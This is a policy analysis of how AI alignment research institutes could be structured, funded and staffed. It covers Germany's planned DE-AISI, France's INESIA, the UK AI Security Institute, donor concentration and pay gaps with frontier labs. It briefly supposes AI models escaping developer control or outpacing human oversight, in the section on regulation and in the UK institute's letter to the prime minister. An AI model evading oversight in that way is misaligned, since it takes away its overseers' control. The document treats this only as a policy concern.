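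The institute's scope is also undecided. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while the later announcement is broader and covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Wählisch describes two camps. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, wants a research institute focused narrowly on threats from frontier models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would add subjects such as privacy, employment and healthcare.

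Even the narrower plans cover the risk of losing control over AI, but they mostly envisage an institute that tests models, writes regular assessments for the government, and does research to support those tasks. Such an institute would have good reason to develop a better test for deception but hardly any reason to employ a theorist. If Germany wants DE-AISI to do alignment research in the full sense, the institute's founding law should list that research as a separate task.

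The argument over the German institute's location is partly about whether it should advise government or do alignment research. Berlin is the seat for the first phase, and Pralle and colleagues would keep the institute there because it will advise ministries at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material. Saarbrücken, which lost the first round, has a university, a cybersecurity research centre, a DFKI site and two Max Planck institutes. Berlin is the better choice for an advisory body, but I'm less sure it is for alignment research, because researchers need to be near colleagues more than near ministers.

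France's institute, INESIA, has no legal personality of its own. It is a federation of four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology institute LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economics ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. France's design is roughly what Germany treats as a first phase. It gave the institute experienced researchers and metrologists at once, but they still work for their home institutions, under those institutions' pay rules and priorities.

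### The argument for a state-owned company

Pralle and colleagues favour turning DE-AISI into a limited liability company (GmbH) owned solely by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds high-risk projects and has had its own law since 2023.

A German federal authority pays its staff under public-sector collective agreements, and these salaries may be too low to attract frontier AI experts. The agreements don't bind a GmbH, a company under private law, in the same way, so it could set its own pay scale.

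That alone would achieve little, because the *Besserstellungsverbot*, or ban on preferential treatment, stops organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A new GmbH could write its own contracts, but it still could not pay more than the federal equivalent.

Section 5 of the SPRIND Act lets SPRIND itself decide to exceed the pay ceiling if there are compelling reasons. The legislators reasoned that an employer in a highly competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make a binding offer. If a ministry had to approve each exception, the candidate might take another job first. Bitkom wants a similar rule for DE-AISI.

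The other part of the argument is that a laboratory's release dates may not fit the budget year. Suppose DE-AISI sets aside €5 million for computing power to study a model due in November, and the laboratory postpones the model until February. Under ordinary budget rules, the institute may lose the money at the end of December or have to ask for it again. It would then be tempted to spend the money on something less useful before the deadline.

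German budget law has an exception called *Selbstbewirtschaftung* (self-administration) that lets an organisation keep money for later years and move it between approved purposes. The SPRIND Act applies this to 30% of SPRIND's annual federal allocation. Most proposals for DE-AISI's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. At €60 million, the same rule would cover €18 million, more than enough for the postponed study.

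Pralle and colleagues point out that choosing a GmbH doesn't bring these benefits automatically. The table separates what the company form provides from what somebody would have to write into a law or the company's articles.

| Benefit | Does the company form provide it? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| A pay scale outside the public-sector agreements | Largely | Nothing further in principle |
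| Pay above that of comparable federal staff | No | An exemption in the enabling law |
| Money that lasts beyond the budget year | No | A budget provision, like SPRIND's 30% |
| Rules designed for a research institute | It makes them possible | Suitable articles of association |
| A ban on regulatory work | No | A clear mandate |
| Freedom from ministerial instructions | No | Limits on the owner's rights |

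Most of what alignment researchers would care about is in the rows marked "no". Without its own law, a GmbH would have civil-service pay and an annual budget, so it would hardly be worth founding.

A suitable law might also provide the necessary exemptions without a company. Germany already lets some research institutions outside the universities carry money over in this way, and the UK institute pays more than the rest of the civil service although it is a directorate of a ministry. These examples don't prove that a German authority could do the same, and Pralle and colleagues leave the question open. But they suggest that the founders should first decide which exemptions they need and then choose the simplest legal form that allows them.

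As sole owner, the government would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information (last row of the table). Pralle and colleagues rightly present this as democratic accountability, but it would also let a minister stop an awkward project. If officials can demand the company's files, a promise to keep a laboratory's secrets from regulators depends on the rules about what those officials may pass on. The law or the company's articles would have to restrict the government's rights to issue instructions and obtain information.

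In July 2026 the federal government told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

### Should the researchers also regulate?

The argument for keeping research separate from regulation is that companies share more with people who can't punish them. This matters especially for alignment research, because researchers often need both the model and an explanation from the company's engineers of how they trained it and what went wrong. A legal order can force a company to hand over a model for testing, but people who expect a fine will explain as little as they can.

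The size of this effect is hard to estimate. The UK institute has had early access to leading models without being a regulator, but nobody knows what the same companies would have shared with a regulator. Industry associations are among the main supporters of keeping institutes separate from regulators, and their members would also benefit from having fewer knowledgeable regulators. The one serious interruption of the UK's access came at the request of the American government, not from fear of British regulation.

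The opposing argument is that an institute's findings may have no effect if they aren't binding. Wählisch points out that an institute can discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or submit the model for another test. The institute may also be less willing to publish harsh criticism, because it depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model. The company can say in its own report that a government institute tested the model, without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

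Wählisch wants a formal procedure for acting on evaluations, which would settle in advance who can demand a correction and when the public should be told about a danger. This conflicts with the proposal to pass on only general findings. A serious threat usually comes from a particular model, and a regulator can't act on it without knowing which one, so Germany can't have both complete confidentiality and a reliable procedure for acting on threats.

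A reasonable compromise is to keep most findings confidential but publish a short list of dangers that the institute must always report, such as a model that can escape its developer's control. Laboratories would then know in advance which findings could not stay confidential. Some might refuse to share their most worrying models, which is a good reason to also give the institute a legal right of access.

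An AI security institute could have a legal right to obtain models without becoming a regulator. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain wreckage and records, but it doesn't license airlines or fine them. It publishes safety recommendations, and recipients must reply, even if only to explain why they won't follow them. An AI institute with the same powers could obtain a model and publish conclusions about it, while a separate regulator decided whether to stop the release.

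The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It lists the lack of a legal right to obtain models separately from the lack of a power to halt their deployment, and a government could give the institute the right without the power. Other gaps include the lack of independent checks of companies' safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting. In a letter to the committee's chair that September, Narayan (2026) had not committed to any particular measure, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

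### Verdicts on the UK institute

In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credited the institute with keeping the UK in touch with the United States and China, but said it faced a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. The Commons committee, also writing that autumn, called the institute's work invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

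Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged the institute "highly effective" but concluded it should rely less on testing models before release, since it can no longer take access for granted. They want it to help British companies that sell AI assurance by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping define what a trustworthy assessor must be able to do. They also propose research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Because the UK is neither of the two AI superpowers, each might accept it as an honest broker, which would help with this research.

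The research proposal fits the institute better than the commercial one. Supporting an assurance industry is a sensible aim for a government, but it would pull staff towards reliability problems, much as paying clients do at Fraunhofer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also advise the institute not to become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. But the institute already funds research through the Alignment Project, and this may be the most useful thing it does for alignment theory.

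The institute can have influence without legal powers. On 29 November 2026, for example, its directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

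The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the view that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The people who hold this view also believe, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

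Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. The newspaper attributed to the letter the phrase that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), these are the prime minister's own words. The difference matters because the directors had stressed how little anyone knows. An institute that advises politicians can't control how they and the press report its advice, so it is important that it can publish the original.

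Prime Minister Burnham responded quickly, announcing a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair and setting out four principles for an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

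## Funding stability

Governments, clients and donors can all stop paying for alignment research. An institute could cope with funding gaps of a few months if its researchers waited and then resumed their work. The best evidence on whether they would comes from American biomedical laboratories, where many people did not wait for funding to return.

### What a late grant does to a laboratory

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied people whose salaries came from an R01, the most common NIH research grant. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and then the head of the laboratory can apply to renew it. About one application in five succeeds. Even then, the money may come late because Congress hasn't passed a budget or the first application failed and the laboratory had to apply again.

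The study covers only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. About a fifth of the renewals came more than 30 days late, and the median delay among those was 88 days. Tham and colleagues identified everyone on each laboratory's payroll in the year before the old grant ran out, and traced their jobs and earnings through tax records. As in the study of Howard Hughes investigators, they compared changes rather than levels, here between laboratories whose renewals were late and those whose renewals came on time.

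Among about 4,200 people in laboratories with only one R01 grant, a late renewal raised the share without a job in the United States by 3 percentage points. When funding arrived on time, that share rose from 4.2% to 12.3% within five years as people moved on, so a delay added more than a third to the usual rise. For doctoral students and postdocs, the increase due to a delay was 6 points, while for faculty it was close to zero. About half of the people who lost US employment because of delays seem to have left the country, and most published less than before. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers, so the delays did not, on average, push people into better jobs.

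Funding delays of more than three months did no more damage than delays of one to three months. A likely reason is that people start looking for another job as soon as their salary is in doubt. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money arrived.

Differences in management seem unlikely to explain why laboratories with late renewals lose more staff. Laboratories that needed several attempts did have more delays, but the results held up when Tham and colleagues accounted for the number of attempts. In 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01, late renewals had no measurable effect on jobs or pay. If delays were only a sign of bad management, they should have predicted departures there too. These laboratories probably moved salaries onto their other grants. Laboratories without that option can face severe cuts. *Science, interrupted* (2023), IRIS's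 summary of an earlier paper by Tham, reports that laboratories with delayed grants cut spending by half overall and by more than 90% in the worst month.

When a grant is late, an alignment group would probably lose people faster than a biology laboratory does, because many of its researchers could earn more at a frontier laboratory. Researchers on fixed-term project money, like the five in Tübingen, are about as exposed to late grants as the postdocs in the study.

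### A field with one main donor

Philanthropists can move much faster than the NIH. Resolution had a confirmed grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. It is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The condition on $52 million of the grant protects the donor more than the institute, because Resolution may never receive that money if it can't find enough good people. The unconditional $108 million has to cover everything else, including a small budget for grants to other alignment groups. Resolution didn't say how many years the grant should last when it announced it. It hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results, so its funding sources will be most concentrated in its first years.

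Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, has received gifts of $70,000 or more from nine donors since 2022, according to its *Funders* list. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of the $50.1 million for which Epoch AI gives amounts, or about 96%. Coefficient Giving's grants ranged from $70,000 for improvements to one benchmark to $22.7 million in October 2026.

The field as a whole also depends heavily on one donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, includes a table of the main funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million from the listed funders in 2025, or 72%. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. These figures are rough because the table counts some money twice and covers policy work and training as well as research. It also leaves out governments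 and what frontier laboratories spend on their own research. Still, no plausible correction would give the field a second donor of similar size.

Coefficient Giving in turn depends on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after one team published a detailed call for proposals. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by the autumn the organisation was allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026 and encouraging grantees to spend more. These unexpected increases have so far been good for researchers, but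 Coefficient Giving could reduce its funding just as quickly.

### How donations stop

AI safety lost a major donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The FTX Future Fund had started that February with money from the exchange. Its staff resigned after the collapse and mentioned "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" in an open letter, quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

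Some researchers at leading universities never received the money FTX had promised them. Others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting. A grantee could thus lose money it had already received, and perhaps already spent. The case also shows a weakness in judging stability by the length of a commitment, since an institute with a five-year promise from FTX would have looked very secure in October 2022.

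The collapse of FTX was a milder shock than losing Coefficient Giving would be. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, points out that FTX's fund supplied only a fairly small part of the money at the time. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) proposes measuring concentration by whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the present one left, which it considers a better measure than the number of funders. Lewars thinks no one could replace Coefficient Giving in that role for many of its grantees.

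Lewars wants people with new AI fortunes to build several large funders, though he concedes that this has drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are rare, so new foundations might hire them away from existing ones or make worse decisions at first. Several funders acting separately are also more likely to back a harmful project, because only one of them has to favor it. Lewars earns his living by advising such donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But his argument about stability is good, and the biology laboratories are evidence for it, since a second grant was enough to prevent the damage that a delay did at other laboratories.

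Most philanthropic funding ends less dramatically. Manifund records that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5–6 million a year, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. A successor started with about $1 million. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce the results of two AI safety competitions in the summer of 2026 but had named no winners by 1 November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for one researcher three days after announcing it, because of his public statements. Of these cases, the Schmidt Sciences delay is closest to what Tham and colleagues measured. An institute with no other money could lose staff during such a delay even if it was eventually funded.

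### The Alignment Project and public grants

The Alignment Project, which combines public money with donations, started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its first backers included two British research funders, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. The project received another £12 million before it announced its first 60 grants. The new backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI institute.

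OpenAI's is the only one of these contributions whose size is public. It was £5.6 million, nearly half of the second instalment. Without the other figures, it is impossible to work out how much of the project's money comes from governments, or how much would be lost if the companies all left at once.

Pooling works well for researchers who have already won a grant, because one administrator holds the money and a single backer's change of mind has little effect. The average grant is £450,000, and OpenAI gives the usual range as £50,000 to £1 million. That can pay a few people for a couple of years, but it can't keep an institute going. Selection was also much slower than Resolution's six weeks. The project shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve them, and announced the winners about seven months after its launch.

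The end of a grant is a difficult time for a research team. The institute announced that applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but the project has told applicants that a similar programme is unlikely that year. A team that counted on a second grant would have had to look elsewhere for money, and some of its members would have looked for other jobs first.

Governments can also stop grants partway through. Between February and August 2025, the NIH terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. The terminations removed about $2.5 billion. A second R01 grant protects a laboratory from a late renewal because the two grants usually run out at different times. It offers much less protection against NIH cuts because the NIH funds both grants.

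### Nvidia's offer of computing power

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia offered British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (trend.at, 2026) reported that the researchers would use it to test agents and develop ways of reducing the risks. The offer averages $50 million a year, or about £37 million, which is more than half of the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million annual budget.

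The comparison overstates the value of Nvidia's offer, because computing power can't pay salaries. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that, when Nvidia made the announcement, it had yet to choose the companies that would provide the service, the technical design or the commercial terms. Most of the computing power is for the wider British safety community, with a share for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

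The $250 million is also Nvidia's own valuation. If the final terms promise a fixed number of processor hours each year, those hours will probably be worth much less in the fifth year than in the first, because newer processors do more work for the same money. If the terms promise a fixed value instead, researchers will get more computing as prices fall, but the amount will depend on whose prices Nvidia uses. Nvidia's cloud partners will provide the service on Nvidia chips, so it may cost Nvidia well under $250 million.

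An institute could still benefit a great deal from the offer. Experiments on open-weight models need processors, and getting them free would leave more money for researchers. But the offer is a supplement for an institute that already has staff. A director who hired people because of it in October would have had neither a contract for the computing power nor money for their wages.

### The arithmetic of losing a funder

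Suppose that each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and that nobody replaces it. An institute with one funder has a 59% chance of keeping it for five years, and so a 41% chance of losing it. If three funders each pay a third of the budget and leave independently of each other, the chance of losing all three is only 7%:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41 \qquad\qquad 0.41^3 \approx 0.07$$

The 10% figure is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. One of the 13 funders in Manifund's table closed in 2026, though it reopened under another name.

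An institute with three funders can expect to lose 41% of its original funding within five years, the same as an institute with one. It is more likely to lose some funding, since the chance that at least one of the three leaves is 79%, but the losses will usually come one funder at a time. It can survive losing a third of its budget by freezing recruitment and looking for a replacement, whereas an institute that loses everything at once has to close. Having three funders also means writing three sets of applications and reports.

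This only works if the funders leave for different reasons. Imagine that all three are people whose wealth is in AI shares, and that every year there is a 5% chance of a crash that makes all of them stop giving. Each also has a 5.3% chance of leaving for reasons of its own, which brings its total risk back to 10% a year. The chance of a crash within five years is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

There is also a chance of about 1% that all three funders leave separately without a crash. This brings the institute's chance of losing all its funding to 24%, although no single funder has become less reliable.

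| Funders, each with a 10% yearly risk of leaving | Chance of losing all within five years | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 41% |
| Three, independent | 7% | 79% |
| Three, with a 5% yearly chance of a shared crash | 24% | 66% |
| Three, with an 8% yearly chance of a shared crash | 34% | 53% |

A 5% risk of a crash undoes half the benefit of having three funders, and an 8% risk undoes about four-fifths of it.

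Much of the new money that alignment researchers hope for depends on the price of AI shares. Resolution mentions two possible sources, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who become rich when Anthropic's shares start trading. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and according to *Most donors get risk wrong*, donors often hold the money they plan to give away "in a single company's stock". A general fall in AI shares would reduce the money available from both sources, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals.

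Epoch AI adds to the risk by investing part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that these investments will do well if AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. This makes some sense, since alignment research would be less urgent if shares crashed because AI had stalled. But share prices can also fall while the technology keeps improving, as happened after 2000, when internet companies collapsed but internet use kept growing. In that case, Epoch AI's reserves would shrink just when its donors had less to give.

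Funders can also be connected through a shared donor. In 2026 Moskovitz, whose money is behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. He helped pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, as well. An institute with grants from all three could still depend heavily on one person, so to find out how well protected it is, it would have to trace the money back to the original donors. For an institute that already relies on Coefficient Giving, the Astralis Foundation is probably a better second funder. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees, although some of its donors may own AI shares too.

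For an organization that relies on donations, the safest second source of money is often a different kind of funder. Government money depends on elections and budgets, while contract income depends on what clients need. Either can fall in the same year as donations, but is less likely to fall for the same reason.

### Speed, size and duration

Base funding is slow to get but lasts a long time. Governments have to agree on a purpose, a budget and usually a legal form, as Germany is finding with its AI institute. Once the funding is in place, an institute can plan around it. The German research organisations, for example, know how fast their base funding will grow until 2030. The sums are moderate, about €25 million a year for an average Max Planck institute, and can't be doubled quickly when a field becomes urgent. Under a formula like Fraunhofer's, an institute that loses clients also loses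 part of its base funding.

Contracts are usually small and end when the work does. Epoch AI has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office and an investment firm, among others, mostly on specific jobs such as an evaluation or a joint report. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants and puts the profit into its public research. An alignment institute could use such profits to cover a gap between grants, but it would need many contracts to pay a permanent staff.

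Philanthropic grants can be large and arrive quickly, but they often cover short periods. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, exceeds $70 million but covers only two years. METR, an AI evaluator, asked in its *Progress Report* (2025) for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work, for the following year alone. The $108 million firmly committed to Resolution would fund an average Max Planck institute for only three or four years.

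The size of a funding request is also connected to how quickly it gets an answer, because few people decide on these grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Someone with that much to spend has good reason to prefer one large institute to dozens of small projects. This helps an ambitious new institute, but a group that needs €300,000 to keep operating through the winter may wait longer for an answer.

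A new alignment institute should start on philanthropic money and use the first two or three years to negotiate base funding, much as CERN's founders began work under a provisional council. It should also arrange for any loss of funding to be gradual. A sole donor could promise a year's notice and, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, money for winding down the work. The institute could also keep six months of spending in cash, about twice the median delay among the late NIH grants. On a budget of €25 million a year, that reserve would be €12.5 million, which a donor on Coefficient Giving's scale could provide in the first grant.

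## Recruiting and keeping researchers

Even an institute with secure funding has to recruit people who could earn more at a frontier laboratory. The pay gap is easiest to see in London, where Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute advertise similar jobs.

### Two employers in London

By June 2026 Anthropic was offering £260,000 to £370,000 a year for a researcher in London to work on AI control and model organisms, according to its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also studies control, listed salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff in *Misuse Red Team*, an advert that closed in September 2026. Anthropic's minimum was almost 80% higher than the institute's maximum. The government also contributes about £21,600 a year to pensions at the top level, but Anthropic gives its staff shares.

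The institute's total salaries haven't changed since at least April 2025, when an advert for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* listed the same five salary levels. Civil service base pay has risen by £4,000 to £6,000 since then, but the institute cut its technical allowance by the same amount. Only the pension contribution grew, because it depends on base pay. Anthropic, by contrast, has raised the top of its advertised range for the London job by 37% since January 2026, when it was £270,000. The later range may include more senior researchers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anybody's pay rose by that much.

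The institute still pays well by the standards of public research. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised fixed-term research posts in September 2026 at roughly a fifth of Anthropic's minimum salary in London. German universities pay postdocs and most group leaders under a collective agreement, and Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes use a similar one. The German figures below are approximate and include the annual bonus.

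| Employer | Post | Yearly salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000, plus shares | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, London | Alignment researcher | £260,000–370,000, plus shares | June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff | £65,000–145,000 | September 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research associate or senior research associate | £45,505–58,482 | September 2026 |
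| German state universities | Postdoc (grade E13) | about €60,000–80,000 | 2025 |
| German state universities | Group leader (grades E14 and E15) | about €70,000–95,000 | 2025 |

A German AI institute exempt from the federal pay cap could pay more than these scales allow, but the salaries it would compete with are rising. According to a report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues, pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023.

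Nonprofits can come closer to laboratory pay. METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but that it will not match the laboratories' equity. Neither source gives pay figures.

Matching frontier laboratories' salaries alone is expensive. A nonprofit with a very large donor can afford it for a few years, but an institute on public pay scales can't offer such salaries. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. If it employed 60 researchers at the salaries Anthropic advertised in San Francisco in March 2026, they would cost $21 million to $30 million a year, about as much as the average Max Planck institute's entire base funding.

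### What shares do to recruitment

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported an estimate that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the typical employee may have had about $10 million. Someone on the UK institute's top salary would need about 50 years to earn that before tax. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives an average of over $40 million, but a few hundred very rich early employees raise that figure.

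These fortunes exaggerate what a new recruit gives up by choosing an institute. Anthropic's employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. A researcher who joins now will receive shares valued at today's price and get rich only if the price keeps rising. The company's current spending on employees is a better guide. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the prospectus that an employee cost an average of $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, so it isn't a measure of what a typical alignment researcher earns.

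Past gains in share value matter a great deal to people already at a laboratory, because technology companies usually hand over promised shares in stages over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. An institute that wants to hire such a person in 2027 may be asking them to give up millions of dollars.

Once employees own their shares and can sell them, the effect could reverse. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to work for £145,000, so the stock market listing might eventually supply independent institutes with experienced researchers who don't need a high salary. An institute would have to decide what to do about any shares these researchers kept. Very high pay doesn't always keep people, either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after the company recruited them with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

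### What freedom is worth

Many scientists care about more than money, and the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much they value other things in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Simply comparing different scientists' salaries would be misleading because the best scientists tend to get job offers with both higher pay and more freedom to publish. The comparison could therefore hide any salary they give up for that freedom.

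Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral work and had received more than one job offer. He then compared the offers each person had received with one another. In simplified form, he estimated

$$\ln w_{ij} = a_i + b\,S_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the salary that employer $j$ offered to scientist $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the job allowed publishing and 0 if it didn't. The term $a_i$ captures whatever makes a scientist attractive to all employers, such as talent, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. A negative $b$ means that the same person got lower offers from employers who allowed publishing.

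Stern found that jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly 25% less. The discount also appeared among offers from employers other than universities, so low academic pay doesn't fully explain it. When Stern left out $a_i$, the term for differences between scientists, the discount disappeared, as one would expect if better scientists get better offers.

The sample was small, and employers who allow publishing may differ in other ways, such as working hours or job security. The pay discount may also apply only to some researchers. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want to take an industry job that didn't allow publishing. The answers varied widely, and some candidates didn't want any extra pay.

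Even if Stern's figure held for alignment researchers, it wouldn't close the pay gap in London. A 25% discount on Anthropic's minimum of £260,000 leaves £195,000, which is £50,000 more than the UK institute's maximum. The discount may also be smaller in this field, because frontier laboratories let their alignment researchers publish a good deal. Anthropic's advert lists writing papers and blog posts among the tasks.

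An independent institute has to offer researchers something a laboratory can't. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page advertises early access to models from several developers and freedom from "product pressure". An employee of one developer could hardly compare how rival companies' models behave before release. Resolution offers senior researchers positions as research directors with substantial control over what their teams study and whom they hire, an arrangement that resembles a Max Planck department.

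The careers of Resolution's founders suggest that a job's purpose can attract some researchers. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took a government job. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination was important and under-resourced. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. These are unusual people, but an institute needs only a few dozen researchers, so it can succeed even if most of the field would turn it down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with attracting top technical talent despite its lower pay.

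### The drain from universities

The best data on AI researchers moving to companies are about university researchers. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and three co-authors used the affiliations on published papers to track researchers' careers. They found a growing net flow from universities to industry, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

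Jurowetzki and his co-authors also estimated that researchers were more likely to leave for industry if they worked in deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, or had more citations per paper. A university that lost 5% of its AI researchers this way could therefore lose far more than 5% of its influence on the field. Those who moved were cited more at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed in industry. Companies may have kept more of their later work private, and the researchers may also have moved on to work that others had less reason to cite.

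The departure of a professor also affects students. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, 2024) studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities that lost professors later founded fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less money. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin checked whether a general decline of the university or its city could explain the result and thought it unlikely. They concluded that the students had probably learned less about AI.

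The number of start-ups that students found is an odd measure for alignment, since training in the field doesn't aim to maximize it. But if students learn less about AI when a professor leaves, they are probably also less prepared to do research on it. An alignment institute that loses a senior researcher to a laboratory may similarly lose some of the people that researcher would have trained.

Both studies use data from before ChatGPT, and neither covers nonprofits or government institutes. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the centre of AI research has since moved decisively to private laboratories, and recommend that universities stop trying to compete at the frontier. Such a retreat would be serious for experimental alignment research, because universities train most of the people independent institutes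 want to hire.

### Who has left so far

The UK institute, METR, Apollo Research and Resolution don't seem to publish retention rates, so the evidence on turnover consists mostly of individual departures.

Several senior people have left the UK institute after short stays. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving joined in 2024 and left for Resolution in 2026. The institute's website also lists the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director.

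Around June 2026, when Resolution was launching, the AI Security Institute was recruiting for its two most senior jobs. It advertised for a director in *Director AISI* and, in *Chief Research Officer*, for someone to lead the organisation with the director. It isn't clear from the adverts whether anyone had resigned or whether either job was new. But a new research chief often changes an institute's priorities, which is a risk for multi-year projects.

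Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute now called CAISI, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Unlike Irving's move, hers took experience out of independent research.

A list of departures can't show whether turnover is high without the total number of staff and their length of service. Frontier laboratories lose many people too. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. An institute that kept two-thirds of its recruits for two years would match OpenAI's retention for much less money.

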